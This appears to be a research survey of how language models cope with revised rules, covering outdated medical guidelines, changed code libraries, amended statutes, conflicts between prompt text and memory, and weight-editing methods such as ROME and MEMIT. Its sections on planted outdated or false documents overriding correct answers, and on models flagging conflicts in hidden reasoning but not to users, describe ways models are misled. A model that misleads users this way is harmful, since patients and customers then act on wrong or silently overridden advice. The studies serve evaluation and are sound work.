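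Small models trained on an invented country would not show how later training changes a commercial model, so researchers could give the same cases to an open model before and after its developers train it to answer users. They could also study real reforms by counting how often an openly published training set states each version of a provision and comparing those counts with the model's errors. India's amendments would be a good choice if the older judgments outnumber the text on the new rules. The test would need far more than ten cases and would have to include contracts that the old law still governs.

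## Clinical guidelines: current and replaced recommendations

Clinical guidelines provide far more revisions to study than any single law reform. A guideline is a set of recommendations from a medical society or health authority on how to diagnose or treat a condition. Doctors may depart from it for good reasons, so it binds them less strictly than a statute. But each version has a publisher and a year, and researchers can compare the old wording with the new.

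*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tests Google's models with a case about a 57-year-old man who has mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Older American guidance recommended medication from a risk of 10%, so his doctor would have advised only lifestyle changes. In 2025 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the threshold to 7.5%, so the doctor should now prescribe a drug as well.

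### Why a replaced recommendation stays in print

Revising a guideline can take a long time. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes a lymphoma guideline on Onkopedia, the portal of the cancer-medicine societies of German-speaking countries. The societies began revising the 2021 version in February 2024, kept all drafts confidential and published the result in October 2025. The 2021 text remained official during those 20 months.

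Medical societies often publish a guideline as a journal article and each revision as a new article. The old article stays in the literature, and the journal has no reason to correct it because it accurately records what the society recommended at the time. It usually contains nothing to show that a newer version exists. Papers that cite it also stay unchanged.

### How often models choose the replaced recommendation

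Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) used this archive to build TempoMed-Bench, the test presented in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They began with about 23,000 articles from PubMed Central, a free collection of medical papers. A language model identified the official guidelines and linked each to earlier versions from the same organisation on the same topic, which produced 3,411 guideline histories. Where the full text was available, a model listed the recommendations that had changed, and another model checked that both versions concerned the same patients and the same decision.

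Guan and colleagues turned each of the remaining 721 pairs into one question. Each question describes a clinical situation, names a guideline and its year, and offers five options: the current recommendation, the replaced one, two distractors that match neither version, and "I don't know". They asked each question three times, presenting the options differently each time.

The table shows six of the 14 models. The remaining answers were "I don't know" or unusable. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the replaced recommendation's share of all wrong choices.

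| Model | Current | Replaced | Either distractor | Replaced, as a share of wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 82% |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2% | 22.7% | 18.8% | 55% |

Each of the 14 models chose the replaced recommendation in 55% to 85% of its wrong answers, compared with the third expected if it had picked at random among the three wrong options. The share is highest for the most capable models. They rarely choose a treatment that neither version recommends, so most of their remaining errors come from confusing the two versions.

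Some of this lean may arise because the distractors are worse medical advice. In a sample question about radiotherapy safety checklists, one distractor is to automate everything, remove human verification and skip the risk analysis. A sensible reader would reject that without knowing either guideline. A stricter test would take every distractor from the official recommendations of other medical societies.

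### Newer guidelines and older versions

On TempoMed-Bench, models were less accurate on newer guidelines. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because newer recommendations appear less often in training text. There may also be no sharp drop because committees base guidelines on published trials, which a model can have learned about before the guideline existed.

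This makes it sound as if models know older guidance better. But the researchers also changed the year in each question to that of the earlier version, which made the replaced recommendation the right answer. Accuracy then fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on current guidelines. GPT-5 went from 79.7% to 37.7%. (The first figure is higher than in the table, apparently because it leaves out unusable answers and "I don't know".)

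The findings are compatible because the first compares guidelines revised in different years, with models always asked for the latest version, while the second compares two versions of the same guideline.

Suppose a model has one default answer for each of twenty guidelines, ten last revised in 2012 and ten in 2023, and ignores the year in the question. Text about the 2012 revisions has had years to accumulate, so the model's default is the current recommendation for nine of those guidelines, but for only six of those revised in 2023. For the other five, the default is the replaced recommendation.

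| Last revised | Correct when asked for the current version | Correct when asked for the replaced version |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 2023 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| All | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

This imaginary model does worse on newer guidelines and is a third as accurate on replaced versions as on current ones. It wrongly gives the older version of some guidelines and the newer version of others, for the same reason.

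The year had some effect on the models' answers. It raised the share of usable answers in which GPT-5 chose the replaced recommendation from about 17% in the original questions to 38%. The increase for GPT-4.1 was much smaller, from about 19% to 27%.

Guan and colleagues suggest that training may make models forget historical knowledge. Models would also get the same low score if they remembered both versions but defaulted to the current one. The questions may also have favoured the current answer, because the description stayed the same when the year changed. In the radiotherapy question, the physicist worries that automation will create new kinds of failure. The newer recommendation addresses this worry by requiring a risk analysis, so the description hints at the newer answer even when the question asks about the older guideline.

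In a third test, five models had to say for every year from 2000 to 2026 whether they agreed with each of the two recommendations. GPT-5 switched at the right time for only 2 of the 55 guidelines (3.6%), and 78% of its answer patterns were inconsistent. However, the standard was harsh, because a model was supposed to endorse the old recommendation in every year before the revision, including years before the older guideline existed. When models stuck to one version throughout, it was usually the current one (about 44 cases, compared with 15 for the replaced one).

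### When the evidence changed and not the rule

Vladika and colleagues tested what eight models had learned from Cochrane reviews. They turned the reviews' abstracts into 16,501 questions, called MedRevQA. Each question has one of three answers: the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Cochrane authors had reviewed 1,535 of the research questions more than once and changed their verdict on 512, which form a second set, MedChangeQA. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but a 2019 review found that they may help a little.

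The evidence about the antibiotics changed, but the drugs presumably worked as well in 2011 as in 2019, so the old verdict is never the right answer to whether they work. An older guideline can still be the right one to apply, because whether a doctor followed the blood-pressure guideline in 2020 depends on the threshold in force that year. MedChangeQA covers changes in evidence, so it can reveal stale errors but not newer-version errors.

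The eight models gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the changed questions. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts would produce it 33% of the time, so these rates are weak evidence for Vladika and colleagues' conclusion that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge.

A model's general caution also affects how often it appears outdated. The outdated verdict was "not enough information" for 237 of the 512 questions. Even with no memory of the reviews, a model that always gave this answer would appear outdated 46% of the time, and one that always answered "supported" would appear outdated 30% of the time.

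The decline on newer reviews is better evidence. On the full set, five models' average scores were lower for reviews from every year after 2016 than for those from any earlier year. The training cutoff can't explain a decline that begins so early. In their explanations, the models also cited specific reviews, many of them a decade old.

The evidence for a link to training text is weaker. The counts of mentions in OLMo's data compare whole years, and Vladika and colleagues did not match individual wrong answers to the text behind them. OLMo had the lowest rate of outdated answers, and its answers agreed better with the latest verdicts than with the old ones, so frequent mention of old reviews evidently doesn't always make a model repeat them.

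### Tests from the second half of 2026

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 87 cases in which official medical advice was reversed or narrowed, such as the routine use of beta-blockers after certain heart attacks. Twelve models were nearly perfect on a separate set of long-settled reversals but did worse on recent ones. Claude Opus 4.5 got 87% of the recent ones right and GPT-4o got 76%. The two sets contain different questions, so a difference in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

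Bergamaschi and colleagues at Google tested more recent changes. They compared the December 2025 and September 2026 versions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, and used Gemini models to write 630 cases about advice that had changed. Seven Gemini models then wrote a plan for each patient, with no options to choose from. On average, 70.9% of the plans followed the updated advice. The same models averaged about 77% on the study's main set of 3,200 cases, but the comparison is rough because the grading instructions differed and Gemini models both wrote the cases and graded the plans. The study did not test Google's largest models.

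Another part of the same study helps separate the effect of a recommendation's age from that of how often it appears in training text. For some conditions, BMJ Best Practice gives different advice in its US and international editions. For example, a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a low cardiovascular risk should start a statin under the US edition but not under the international one. The models scored 11 points higher on the US versions of such cases. Age can't explain the difference, because both editions are current. As Bergamaschi and colleagues suggest, the reason is probably that the training data contains more American medical text.

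Tests of guideline knowledge can also go out of date. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on current cancer guidelines and tested it on MedGUIDE, an existing benchmark. After training, its score rose from 63% to 82% on liver cancer, where the guideline had not changed, but fell from 33% to 23% on lung cancer, where the answer key was largely out of date. GPT-5.4 scored 82% against the same lung cancer key, so it may still be giving replaced advice, although some of the key's answers may still be valid.

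### Why search did not settle the matter

A model that can look up the guideline should not need to remember it. Guan and colleagues tested this with two systems that let a model search medical databases, ToolUniverse and Biomni. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model and search system | Current guidelines | Replaced guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | −1.20 | +3.58 |
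| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | +1.10 | +2.21 |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | +5.60 | +14.14 |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | −3.15 | +5.89 |

Search always raised accuracy on replaced guidelines, where the models had the most room to improve, but the best combination reached only 52%. On current guidelines, search lowered accuracy in two of the four cases.

In an example from Guan and colleagues, a system answered a question about following up patients with a tumour of the digestive tract incorrectly, even though it had found the right Spanish guideline among other documents. They attribute the error to conflicts between the retrieved documents, but it may have a simpler explanation. According to the search log, when the system opened the guideline's database entry, it received the abstract, which doesn't mention follow-up, so it hadn't read the relevant recommendation.

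Models follow updated guidelines much more often when given the text. In Google's test, web search raised the share of plans that followed the updated advice by 4.6 percentage points, and supplying the updated text raised it by 15.0. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* reports that GPT-4's agreement with the World Health Organization's 2024 hepatitis B guideline rose from 51% to 91% when the model had access to it. The test used only five cases, all chosen from areas where the 2024 guideline differs from the 2015 version, but the researchers ran it only days after the new guideline appeared, so the model could not have learned it in training.

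A search can also return the replaced version, since it is still in print. All seven Gemini models did worse with the outdated text than with no text. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, one outdated recommendation, labelled with its year, caused a Qwen model to change 37% of its correct medical answers and a Llama model to change 30%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 75% and 66%. GPT-5.5 initially gave most of the current answers, but it changed 74 of those 83 when given an outdated document.

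The year on a document shows when its advice began, but not when it ended. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old text and dated the question once before the change and once after it. The dates alone had little effect. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer at the right point in all 50 cases.

Models can give incomplete answers even when they are shown the updated guidance. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for each of 1,709 revisions. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98% of the revisions, but only 78% of its answers included everything that had changed. Some omissions were harmless, and 92% of the answers were clinically correct.

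Incomplete answers more often left something out, such as a condition on which patients the advice covers, than repeated the old rule. Of the answers from Qwen3-4B, the small model that Zeng and colleagues studied most closely, 41.5% were incomplete but only 5.9% kept outdated content. Outdated content appeared most often when a revision changed only how strongly the guideline recommended something (10.7%), and least often when the revision added a new recommendation (3.0%), which leaves little old text to repeat.

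## When the new rule is in the prompt and the old one is in memory

If a shop puts its new 14-day return window in the prompt, the model doesn't need to have learned the change in training. But the old 30-day window is still in its weights, and at least three things can go wrong.

The model can ignore the new rule and tell the buyer of the March kettle that she has 30 days. It can apply the new rule wrongly, for example by counting the 14 days from delivery instead of from purchase. It can also mix the two versions. If the old policy allowed 60 days for gifts and the new one has no such exception, the model might answer "14 days, or 60 for a gift."

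Only some of these mistakes come from memory. To identify them, a tester has to know what the model would answer without the new text. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of code generation, therefore asks each question alone, and then again with a text that contradicts the model's first answer. *HealthContradict* (2025) uses a similar comparison to measure "over-reliance on parametric knowledge", which it defines as the share of initially wrong answers that stay wrong after the model receives correct text. If a model gets 60 of 100 return questions wrong without the policy and still gets 6 of those wrong with it, the rate is 10%. Despite the measure's name, some of those 6 mistakes may not come from memory. The model may have used the new return window but miscounted the days, so someone has to read the answers to find the cause.

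### Library changes in the prompt

*When LLMs Lag Behind*, from April 2026, tested models on real revisions and classified their failures. The researchers collected 270 changes to popular Python libraries from release notes: 45 deprecated functions with a recommended replacement, 128 functions whose name, parameters or return value changed, and 97 new functions. All the changes appeared in versions released after December 2023, later than the training cutoffs of all 11 models.

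The researchers asked the model for a short program that used the changed function correctly. Each prompt included a brief description of the change, either alone or with the function's official documentation. In a further setting, they also asked the model to reason first and check its own code.

They used two measures. The adoption rate is the share of programs that used the change at least in part, as judged by another model, GPT-5 mini. The executable rate is the share of those programs that ran under the new library version. It leaves out programs that ignored the change, because they might run by calling some other function. An executable rate of 66% therefore doesn't mean that 66% of all programs worked. The last column of this table, calculated from the study's counts, gives that figure:

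| Prompt | Adopted the change | Ran, among programs that adopted it | Adopted it and ran, among all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 74.6% | 42.6% | 34% |
| Description and documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% | 58% |
| The same, with reasoning and a self-check | 95.0% | 73.9% | 67% |

(The last column is not exactly the product of the other two, because the study's averages give each type of change equal weight.)

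The first row is weak evidence of whether models follow a rule in the prompt, because the prompt often left out part of the rule. For example, a description can mention a new function without listing its parameters. The documentation supplied the missing details, whereas the descriptions in *LibEvoBench* left out function names and versions.

All eleven models were small or old. Ten were open models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, and the eleventh, GPT-4o mini, did best. With the full prompt and a self-check, 215 of its 270 programs (80%) adopted the change and ran. Current models would very likely do better.

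### How many failures came from the old version

In the best setting, the 11 models wrote 2,970 programs. Of these, 1,994 adopted the change and ran, 781 adopted it but did not run, and 195 did not adopt it.

Of those 195, about 32 used only the old function and 24 mixed old and new. In 82 cases the model left out the required change, and the rest were mostly inventions or irrelevant code. About 1% of all programs therefore relied entirely on the old function, and fewer combined the two. These counts are rough because GPT-5 mini's labels for adoption differed from human reviewers' in 8.6% of the programs the reviewers checked, which is more than the 6.6% of programs it marked as not adopting the change.

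Stale errors are probably more common than the labels indicate. In about 75 of the 82 omissions, the model called the right function but ignored the change to its parameters, possibly because it wrote the old form from memory. Omitting a new function is different. For example, GPT-4o mini was asked to use NumPy's new `unique_values` but called the older `unique`. That function still existed, so the model disobeyed the instruction without applying an expired rule.

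Of the 781 programs that adopted the change but failed, about 208 had wrong parameters, some of which may also have been old ones. In roughly 125, the model used the right function but was wrong about what it does, such as what type of result it returns. About 374 failed for reasons unrelated to the change, such as syntax errors. Even if every wrong parameter and every ignored parameter change were a stale error, stale errors and mixtures would account for about 11% of all programs, slightly less than the unrelated mistakes.

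When a guideline changed, the small model that Zeng and colleagues studied most closely left out part of the change far more often than it repeated the old advice.

### Self-checks and compiler messages

In the self-check, the model was told to confirm that the removed function was absent, the replacement had all its required parameters and the code was valid. If any of these checks failed, it was to rewrite the program. The paper reports that reasoning and self-checking together raised the executable rate by 11% in relative terms, from 66.4% to 73.9%. The self-check contributed about six points of the 7.5-percentage-point increase.

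Nearly two thirds of the improvement came from five of the 33 combinations of model and type of change. CodeLlama 13B went from 14% to 64% on modified functions, and the four DeepSeek-R1 models improved by 17 to 31 points on new functions. GPT-4o mini gained 7 points on modified functions, 11 on new ones, and none on deprecated ones. A self-check seems to help most when a model makes many basic mistakes.

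Keeping a faulty draft in the prompt is also risky. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that wrong solutions in the prompt led models towards similar errors in later attempts, even when the prompt marked them as wrong. If the shop's model has drafted an answer with the 30-day window, it may be safer to discard the draft and ask again than to have the model correct it.

An outside check is more reliable. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev et al., 2026) tested seven recent models on 30 Rust programming tasks, each requiring a library function that had recently changed. Rust's compiler rejects a call with the wrong parameters before the program can run. The prompts included comments and tests but not the library's new documentation, so the first attempt mainly tested what the models remembered or could infer.

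| Model | Compiler errors, first attempt | Compiler errors, after feedback | Passed the tests, first attempt | Passed the tests, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52% | 7% | 43% | 85% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 65% | 13% | 35% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68% | 17% | 27% | 78% |
| GLM 5.2 | 80% | 45% | 20% | 53% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 90% | 43% | 10% | 48% |

The first column measures more than outdated knowledge. The same models also produced compiler errors in 46% to 86% of their first attempts at translating difficult C programs into Rust, a task that involved no library updates. But the improvement after feedback shows that recent models can often correct a call once a message in the prompt identifies the problem, though they had up to 15 rounds to do so.

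Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues also developed software that checks a program while the model is writing it. The software temporarily completes the unfinished code so that the compiler can read it, and interrupts the model at the first definite error. With this method, Opus 4.8 had no compiler errors left on the 30 tasks, but its test score rose only slightly, to 87%. A program can compile and still do the wrong thing. Return policies and statutes usually have no such automatic check.

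### Statutes with altered wording

Early evidence from law comes from a copying test. In *BLT*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) altered a detail in a subsection of the US Code, the official collection of federal statutes, for example by raising a number by one or replacing "shall" with "may". They then pasted the altered section into a prompt and asked for the exact text of that subsection. A model that returned the original wording had evidently relied on memory.

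GPT-4-turbo returned the original wording instead of the altered text in 44 of 1,000 trials, Claude 2.1 in 17, GPT-4o in 10 and Google's chat-bison in 4. In many of the other errors, the models copied the wrong subsection. In a smaller set of 100 trials, GPT-3.5-turbo made 44 errors and never returned the original wording, while Claude 2.1 copied 87 subsections correctly whether or not the researchers had altered them. The main difficulty was finding the right passage, and the old wording caused only a small part of the errors.

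The prompt included no notice that the statute had been amended. Some of the alterations, such as a different letter in a cross-reference, could pass for typing errors, and a notice might have reduced the number of old versions returned. The results are also old. They show that a model could replace text in its prompt with text from memory, but they are a poor guide to how often current models do so.

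Applying an amended statute is harder than copying it. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 31 types of revision to test five models that predict the outcome of Chinese criminal cases. Courts have often not yet ruled under a new provision, so the researchers compared each model's predictions before and after a revision. For example, if a revision removes a kind of conduct from an offence, the model should no longer predict a conviction for a defendant who did only that.

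The models were reliable when the revision should have left the outcome unchanged and much less reliable when it should have changed the outcome. The good results don't show that the models applied the revisions, because a model that ignored every amendment would pass all the tests in which nothing should change. Language models adapted better only when the revision changed the penalty. All the models did better when the revision stated a change explicitly than when different wording implied it.

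*TW-LegalBench*, by Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026), describes these failures as a return to outdated legal concepts from training. That interpretation depends on whether the models received the amended article, which Han and colleagues do not specify in their presentation of the study. A model that predicted the old outcome despite having the article failed to use it, but one without the article may not have known about the change.

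### How readily recent models follow the prompt

When a sentence in the prompt contradicts a simple fact learned in training, recent models follow the prompt almost every time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions about stable facts, such as who directed a film, and put a false answer just before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false answer in 99.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 98.4%.

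In another version, the model first answered from memory, then was shown the false sentence and told that a new source disagreed. The rates fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. The same thing can happen in a shop's chat if the model tells a customer "30 days" and only then retrieves the new policy. It is probably better to supply the policy before the model first answers.

Better-known facts were harder to override after the model had committed itself to an answer. Jeripity Venkata used the monthly page views of Wikipedia articles to estimate how familiar each fact was, and fitted the relation

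log(odds of following the prompt) = a + b · log(page views + 1)

where a and b are constants fitted for each model. For Claude, b was −0.39. With natural logarithms, a tenfold rise in page views multiplies the odds by about 0.41. If Claude followed the prompt 90% of the time for one group of facts, odds of 9 to 1, it would do so about 79% of the time for facts with ten times as many views. By analogy, a widely quoted old rule may be harder to replace than an obscure one, but page views are only a rough stand-in for attestation.

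The prompt's instructions had an even larger effect. With instructions to answer only from the document, the models gave its false answer nearly every time. With instructions to use their own knowledge, they gave it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

Older studies seem to contradict these results. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept the memorised answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed a contradicting text about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to how the texts were made. Longpre and colleagues replaced a name in an existing passage, so the rest of the passage still fitted the original answer, whereas Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the new one. This is plausible, but the models also changed a great deal in those three years.

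Researchers looking for the parts of a model that determine whether it follows the prompt or memory have examined attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. Some heads mostly favoured the prompt and others memory. But *Memory vs. Context?* describes later experiments in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. Adjusting a single head is therefore not a dependable way to make a model follow a new rule.

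### When following the prompt is the mistake

In those experiments the sentence in the prompt was false, so following it produced a wrong answer. But a shop that has changed its policy wants the model to follow the prompt. A model can't always tell the two situations apart, because a true revision from after its cutoff contradicts its memory just as an error does. If an employee types "41 days" instead of "14", a model that always follows the prompt will offer customers 41 days.

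In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) studied whether models mention a conflict between the prompt and their memory. They selected 86 questions about health, psychology and economics that all five of their models could answer reliably, and had a language model write documents supporting a plausible wrong answer. They also used two existing sets of misleading texts. In all but one of the sets, the models chose the document's answer more often than the correct one, and only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict.

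GPT-5.4 pointed out conflicts most often. Gemini and two open models noted the conflict much more often in their written reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. Many chat products hide that reasoning, so a user would see only a confident answer. Models that mentioned a conflict to the user were more likely to keep the correct answer, though this doesn't show that mentioning it was the cause.

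The researchers then placed the false documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet or updating private notes. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other four models. GPT-5.4 usually did the task, and when it did, it corrected the false claim more often than any other model. None of the five consistently became more cautious as the risk increased.

Resisting documents that contradicted memory was always right in these tests because the questions had stable answers that the models already knew. The results don't justify training models to resist such documents in general. When a rule has been revised, that training could make models apply the old version more often. A fair test would include both genuine and false revisions and report the results for each separately.

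The wording of the prompt can help the model tell the new rule from the old one. "For purchases from 1 March, this 14-day window replaces the earlier 30-day window" explains the conflict with the model's memory and shows which purchases the change affects, while "Returns: 14 days" does neither. In the medical tests by Ahmed and colleagues, stating an end date for the old advice also helped the larger Qwen model choose the right version.

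### Which rules are hardest to replace

Current models will probably use the new rule in most cases if the prompt states it clearly and completely and the question asks directly about what changed. If the prompt gives a 14-day window and the customer asks how long the window is, the model has little to do except copy the number. The near-perfect rates for false sentences about film directors suggest that it usually will.

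Rules are more resistant when a small detail changes inside something familiar. The library study shows this most clearly. With full documentation and a self-check, the average results by type of change were:

| Type of change | Adopted the change | Ran, among programs that adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Deprecated function with a replacement | 99.2% | 78.9% |
| New function | 98.2% | 74.8% |
| Modified function | 87.7% | 67.9% |

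Modified functions accounted for 173 of the 195 programs that did not adopt the change. A new function name is hard to overlook, but a modified function often keeps its name, and the model may still write its old parameters. Replacements for deprecated functions were also easier to adopt because many of them were already in the training data.

The difficulty depends on the kind of change as well as its size. In *LawShift*, language models handled new penalties, which are often just new numbers, better than new conditions for an offence. A penalty appears directly in the answer, but a new condition can change the outcome only if the model checks it against the facts, and the model may reach its usual verdict without doing so. For the shop, a rule that "opened kettles are returnable only if unused" may therefore be harder to introduce than a shorter return window, especially if the customer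 mentions making tea but never says the kettle was used.

Neither the library tests nor BLT could detect newer-version errors, because the version in the prompt was always the right one. A model that always followed the prompt would get a perfect score, but it would still wrongly refuse the February kettle if the prompt contained only the 14-day rule.

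## Editing a rule inside the model

An operator who puts a new rule in the prompt has to supply it in every conversation. Knowledge editing instead writes the rule into the model's weights, usually by changing only one or a few layers. This is a much smaller intervention than training the model on a whole policy document.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every piece of the text as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and updates it in two stages. The first brings in information from earlier in the text, and the second processes each piece separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated the last step of the second stage as a lookup table. Its input is a key k, which encodes a subject such as the Space Needle. The layer multiplies the key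 by a table of weights W to get a value v, which encodes what the model recalls about the subject, such as its location in Seattle:

W k = v

The researchers used causal tracing to find the layers that matter most for recalling a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL on a sentence about the Space Needle, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's name, which made the model less likely to answer "Seattle". In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its original state and measured how much of the lost probability came back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

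Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes W in one such layer. It first computes the subject's key k\*, averaged over several short texts that end with the subject's name. It then searches for a value v\* that would make the model give the new answer. Finally, it changes W so that k\* returns v\* while the layer's outputs for other keys change as little as possible. "As little as possible" means the smallest sum of squared changes, so this is a least-squares problem, and it has an exact solution:

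W_new = W + (v\* − W k\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*)

The first bracket is the difference between the target value, v\*, and the current one. C summarises which keys occur in ordinary text, using an estimate from Wikipedia, and makes the change smaller along directions that many other keys use. Multiplying both sides by k\* turns the fraction into 1, so the new table returns exactly v\*.

A toy layer with two-number keys shows how this works and how it can go wrong. If W is (30, 15) and the shop's key is (1, 0), the layer returns 30 days. If ordinary keys are spread evenly in all directions, C cancels out. The gap is 14 − 30 = −16, so the update changes W to (14, 15). The shop's key now returns 14, and another shop with the key (0, 1) still gets 15. But a third shop with the key (0.6, 0.8) used to get 0.6 × 30 + 0.8 × 15 = 30 days and now gets 20.4. Its policy was not revised, but the edit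 changed its result because its key overlaps with the edited one.

ROME handles one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) presented in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes many at once by minimising the squared error over old and new pairs together:

Σ_old ‖W k − v‖² + Σ_new ‖W k − v‖²

Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't require the new facts to fit exactly, and it spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters). After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions, compared with 21.0% after 10,000 ROME edits made one after another.

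### How researchers score an edit

Three measures have become standard. Reliability, called efficacy in the early papers, is how often the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit. Generalisation is how often it gives that answer when the question is reworded. Locality, or specificity, is how well the edit preserves answers that should not change. For the shop, a tester could test these in order by asking how long the return window is, how many days a customer has to bring something back, and how long another shop's return window is.

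Scores on direct and reworded questions about an edited fact mean little without a test of whether answers about similar subjects stayed correct. In the ROME experiments on GPT-2 XL, ordinary further training on a new fact made it more likely than the old one in 100% of direct questions and 88% of reworded ones. But for similar subjects that should not have changed, the correct answer remained more likely in only 40% of cases, down from 78% before the edit. ROME scored 100%, 96% and 75% on the same three tests.

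### Why a rule is harder to change than a fact

A fact about the Space Needle has one answer, but a rule counts as changed only if the model can state the 14-day return window, recognise it when someone writes "two weeks", and apply it to any purchase on any date. The model also has to adjust any rules that depend on that window. If the shop allows exchanges "until the return window closes", for example, the exchange deadline has to change too.

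ROME also attaches the new value to the name of a subject. A customer who asks whether a kettle bought on 10 March can be returned on 30 March doesn't mention the return window, so the question may not produce the key that the edit changed. Meng and colleagues noted that ROME's edits work in only one direction and said they had not studied logical or numerical knowledge.

Early tests of whether an edit also changes related answers used facts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) presents one such test, RippleEdits. For example, after an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, RippleEdits checks whether the model also changes its answer about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. Editing methods averaged 38% to 66%, even though the researchers counted only edits that had worked and questions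 the model could answer beforehand. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better, scoring 29 points higher than the editing method ROME for one LLaMA model.

In the ROME failures that Cohen and colleagues examined on these tests, the model gave the original answer only about a fifth to a quarter of the time. In the rest it gave no answer, a different wrong answer or unrelated text. After ROME edits, GPT-J got 54% of the logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. The researchers suggest this is because popular subjects have more related facts to update. The same may be true of widely discussed rules.

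*MQuAKE* (2023) found a similar gap. Models recalled edited facts almost perfectly but did much worse on questions that required those facts as an intermediate step. They did substantially better when they wrote out their reasoning, and worse as the number of simultaneous edits grew.

### Redefining the geometric mean

*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuleEdit-200, a benchmark that tests edits to rules directly. RuleEdit-200 extends an earlier benchmark of 80 geometry rules to 200 rules from mathematics and physics. Google's Gemini wrote a false version of each rule, and an annotator checked that its three forms agreed.

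One edit redefines the geometric mean. The true geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so for 16 and 9 it is √144 = 12. The edited rule takes the square root of their sum:

| Form | What the prompt asks for | Edited answer |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | The formula for the geometric mean of a and b | √(a + b) |
| Description | The same rule in words | The square root of the sum of the numbers |
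| Instance | The geometric mean of 16 and 9 | √(16 + 9) = 5 |

A false rule makes a clean test, because a model that answers 5 can't have learned it from ordinary text. Besides the three standard measures, the benchmark scores how often the model applies the rule correctly to numbers ("instance portability") and whether it holds the rule consistently across all three forms ("rule understanding"). Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, graded the answers. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters:

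| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Applied to numbers | Consistent across forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 93.2% | 39.8% | 33.9% | 15.4% |
| MEMIT | 97.2% | 51.7% | 36.5% | 20.3% |
| GRACE (memory added to the model) | 92.3% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 2.1% |
| Rule stated in the prompt | 92.6% | 66.7% | 52.8% | 27.2% |
| DMLE (the new method) | 96.5% | 58.2% | 63.5% | 85.5% |

All five methods would count as successes if reliability were the only measure. With GRACE, the model gave the new answer to the original question but almost never to a reworded one. Even with DMLE, the model got more than a third of the numerical applications wrong. Locality was about 50% for ROME, MEMIT and DMLE, but the main results don't include a score for the unedited model, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall the edits caused.

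The new method's performance also depends heavily on the model. On LLaMA-3-8B, it scored only 54% on reliability, 41% on numbers and 46% on consistency.

### Different layers for formulas and numbers

DMLE (Distributed Multi-Layer Editing) comes from a causal-tracing analysis. Wang and colleagues traced each form of each rule separately. For every layer they calculated

r = p(answer | noisy subject, this layer restored) − p(answer | noisy subject)

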